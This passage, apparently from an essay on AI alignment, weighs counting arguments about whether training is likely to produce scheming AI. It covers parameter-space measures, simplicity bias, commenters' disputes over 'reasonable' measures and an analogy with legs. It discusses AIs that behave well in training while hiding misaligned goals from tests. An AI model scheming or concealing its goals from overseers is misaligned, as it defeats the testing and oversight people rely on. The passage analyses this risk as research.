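In this experiment, the uniform distribution over parameter settings is also the only one that a symmetry group leaves unchanged, since flipping the signs of some parameters turns any setting into any other. Weighting all mappings equally predicts almost certain failure, while weighting all parameter settings equally comes close to what training does when there is enough data. Both symmetries are mathematically exact, so only experiments could show which one gives a useful prediction. They have done so for small classifiers, which don't have goals in the sense that matters for scheming.

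Pakman and colleagues think the volume hypothesis is best understood as a consequence of a bias towards simple functions. They review evidence that a network with random parameters is much more likely to compute a simple function than a complicated one, and that the probability falls roughly exponentially as complexity rises. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) cites a supporting theorem, which shows that functions that much narrower networks can also compute occupy disproportionately large regions of a wide network's parameter space. The paper leaves open whether the bias extends to everything with a short program, as the universal prior would require, and what it implies for practical training methods.

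For scheming, the relevant quantity is how much of the parameter space that fits the training data belongs to schemers. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) offers a method that could measure a small part of this. The method estimates the size of the region around a trained network in which the network's behaviour stays nearly the same. Researchers could in principle train one network to scheme and another not to, and compare the two regions. But there may be many separate regions of each kind, and the method measures only the one around a given network. The result would also apply only to one architecture and one set of data, so it would not provide a privileged measure over goals in general.

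### Do all reasonable measures agree?

Some people who expect misaligned AI think none of this matters. In the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, one of them accepts that every counting argument needs a measure, but argues that most goals differ from what humans want under every measure that seems reasonable.

The form of this argument is sound. Symmetry under swapping welfare and staples allowed infinitely many distributions, and nearly all of them gave a probability of 1/2 that w is below one half. But in that case the symmetry group defined which distributions to consider, and a short proof covered all of them, while "reasonable" has no such definition. Before deep learning, someone could have said that under every reasonable measure, most functions that fit the data fail on new cases. Measures that favour simple functions turned out to be reasonable too,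 and they give the opposite answer. For goals, the universal prior could put the odds of scheming at a million to one in favour or a thousand to one against, depending on the language.

The measures also need to agree on the share of misaligned goals among AIs that pass training, which they may not do even if they agree on the share among all goals. Suppose two measures each give 0.1% to well-meaning goals, all of which do well in training, and 99.9% to misaligned ones. Under the first, misaligned goals that do well in training total 0.9%, so they make up 90% of the goals that do well. Under the second, they total 0.01% and make up about 9%.

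Another commenter replies by citing the counting argument's premise that almost every goal does well in training if the AI is capable enough to scheme. Nearly all misaligned goals would then pass, and the second measure would be impossible. The commenter limits this claim to AIs that can scheme, and allows that counting provides negligible evidence if scheming is ruled out for other reasons. So the argument has some force for very capable AIs, but it still assumes that training produces the goals that pass in roughly the proportions the measure gives them.

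A critic in the same discussion doubted that assumption. By similar reasoning, image classifiers and speech synthesisers should not work, since the bad ways to extend their training data vastly outnumber the good ones. Language models follow instructions in other languages even when developers gave them examples only in English. The other side can answer that developers can test for these abilities, while a schemer's goal stays hidden during tests. That difference is real, but the answer relies on a claim about what training can detect, which counting goals does not support.

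The May 2026 post answers the claim that friendly goals are too rare with an analogy to legs. Evolution produces legs easily, even though very few of the possible organisms as intelligent as a mouse would have them. A feature's rarity among the possibilities is no obstacle when the process selects for that feature.

The commenter the author was replying to had already conceded much of this. Using the first numbers that came to mind as an illustration, the commenter put the chance that a superintelligent network is friendly at one in 10^9999 if the network is random, about 20% if it is built from a model trained on human text, and perhaps 50% after further training. The commenter agreed that almost all of the difference between the first number and the last comes from beliefs about training.

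The analogy with legs also has a weakness. Selecting for running selects for legs because an animal can't run without them, but an AI may behave well in training without having good goals, so selecting for good behaviour doesn't necessarily select for good goals. The author claims only that we don't know how hard it is to build a process that reliably produces AIs that leave us alive. To find out, we would need evidence of how training shapes goals when different goals earn the same score. The experiment with the coin began to provide such evidence for a much simpler agent.
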